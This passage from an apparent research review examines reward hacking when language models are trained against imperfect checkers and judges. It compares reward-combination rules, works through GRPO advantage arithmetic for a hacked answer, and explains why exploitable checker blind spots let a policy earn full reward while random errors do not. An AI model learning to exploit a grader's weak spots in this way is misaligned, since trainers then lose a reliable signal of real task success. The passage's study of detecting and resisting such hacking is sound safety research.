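Under the equal-weight sum, hacking earns more reward than trying to solve the problems until the model gets 55% of them right, and a model that has switched to hacking gets little practice at arithmetic. The conditional bonus does worse because the hack also receives the point it guarantees to a low-scoring pass. Check-first ordering limits the damage from a bad judge but is the most vulnerable of the combined rules to a bad checker. A sum that weights the judge heavily resists the hack about as well as the product does, but it would also let a fooled judge override a correct checker. Damani and colleagues compared the product only with the equal-weight sum.

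The product's benefit may also depend on whether the training update divides by the group's standard deviation. If one hack appears in a group with three honest failures, the product gives rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Ordinary GRPO does divide, which gives the hack an advantage of +1.73, the same as with the check alone. Damani and colleagues skip the division, so in their setup the hack's advantage would be only 0.04, compared with 0.75 with the check alone. A trainer who keeps the division would need the judge to score hacks at exactly zero, or a veto like the one in *V-Rubrics*, which sets the whole reward to zero.

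With the product, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to nearly zero, even though 10% of the example answers the discriminator learned from were hacks. Damani and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator learning that hacked answers came from the model. Training on the discriminator alone also produced little hacking, but it improved accuracy only a little. Damani and colleagues don't claim that their method will always prevent hacking.

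### Random errors and exploitable errors

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and corrupted the test results at random. In their main experiment, they inverted the results for a whole group of answers with probability p. Late in training, the average score on the true tests was 0.890 without errors. The score was within 1 point of that when p was 5% to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. Because each setting had only a few runs, the loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

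The reason is simple if we ignore clipping. Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of each advantage A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A

At an error rate of 20%, the update keeps 60% of its strength and still points the right way. At 50%, it averages zero. Errors did somewhat more damage when they hit individual answers than when they hit the whole group, with best scores of 0.864 and 0.891 at a 10% error rate.

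These errors are random, and the researchers drew new ones each time a prompt came up, so the policy couldn't learn to cause them. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one wrong answer in ten. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average, whatever the policy writes. If the checker instead passes every wrong answer with a certain feature, and one in ten has that feature at first, the error rate starts out the same, but the policy can learn to put the feature in every answer and earn 1 each time.

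Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model blind spots that persist. Two other studies also draw errors at random, at rates that depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) does this for code, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does it for math, with 10% of wrong answers passing and 20% of correct ones failing. One correction in the math study replaces a pass with 1.29 and a fail with −0.14, so that a wrong answer averages 0 and a correct one averages 1. Models trained with corrected rewards stay close to those trained without errors. This correction works only while the error rates stay fixed, but an exploited error becomes more common as training goes on.

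Persistent checker errors aren't always harmful. For example, a checker that rejects every answer in percentage points trains the policy to report proportions, which is harmless if the analysis is otherwise sound.

The hardest result to reconcile with the hacking studies is from a later study of rubric judges (September 2026). Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to 12 different judges, then had three frontier models grade the results. Judges that agreed more with the frontier models didn't reliably produce better policies. On the mixed medical test, Grok 4.20 was a less accurate judge than GPT oss 20B, but the policy trained with it scored 0.46, against 0.37 for the policy trained with GPT oss 20B. Gemma 4 26B cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8% relative to the frontier graders, and its policies came within 1 point of the best judge's on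 average. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, so it might do less well on a new task.

Very weak judges still did harm. The worst one lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on hard medical tasks from 0.08 to 0.03, and the model's answers shrank to about one token.

These judges were real models, whose errors are unlikely to be purely random, so randomness can't fully explain why training tolerated those errors. The study's measure of success may be part of the explanation. Frontier models graded the trained policies against rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model would also have looked successful by that measure. Plesner and colleagues say they ran no dedicated test for exploitable judge biases. On the legal and financial tasks, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every judge, close to the 5,000-token limit. The researchers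 didn't determine whether the extra text was useful detail or padding.

Training length may matter too. The September study scored its medical policies at step 99, while Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy got worse only after step 200. The studies' setups differed, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a short run gives a policy less time to find a judge's weak spots.

A direct test would hold the error rate fixed and vary whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors, but none of these studies does this. Until someone runs it, the difference between random and exploitable errors is a good explanation of the April result but only a partial one of the September result.

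A trainer can watch for exploitation without knowing which rule best resists it. Mahmoud and colleagues sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With a strong judge, that likelihood kept moving toward the likelihood with the rubric until the end of training. With a weak judge, it stopped getting closer partway through, within 100 steps of when the frontier panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.
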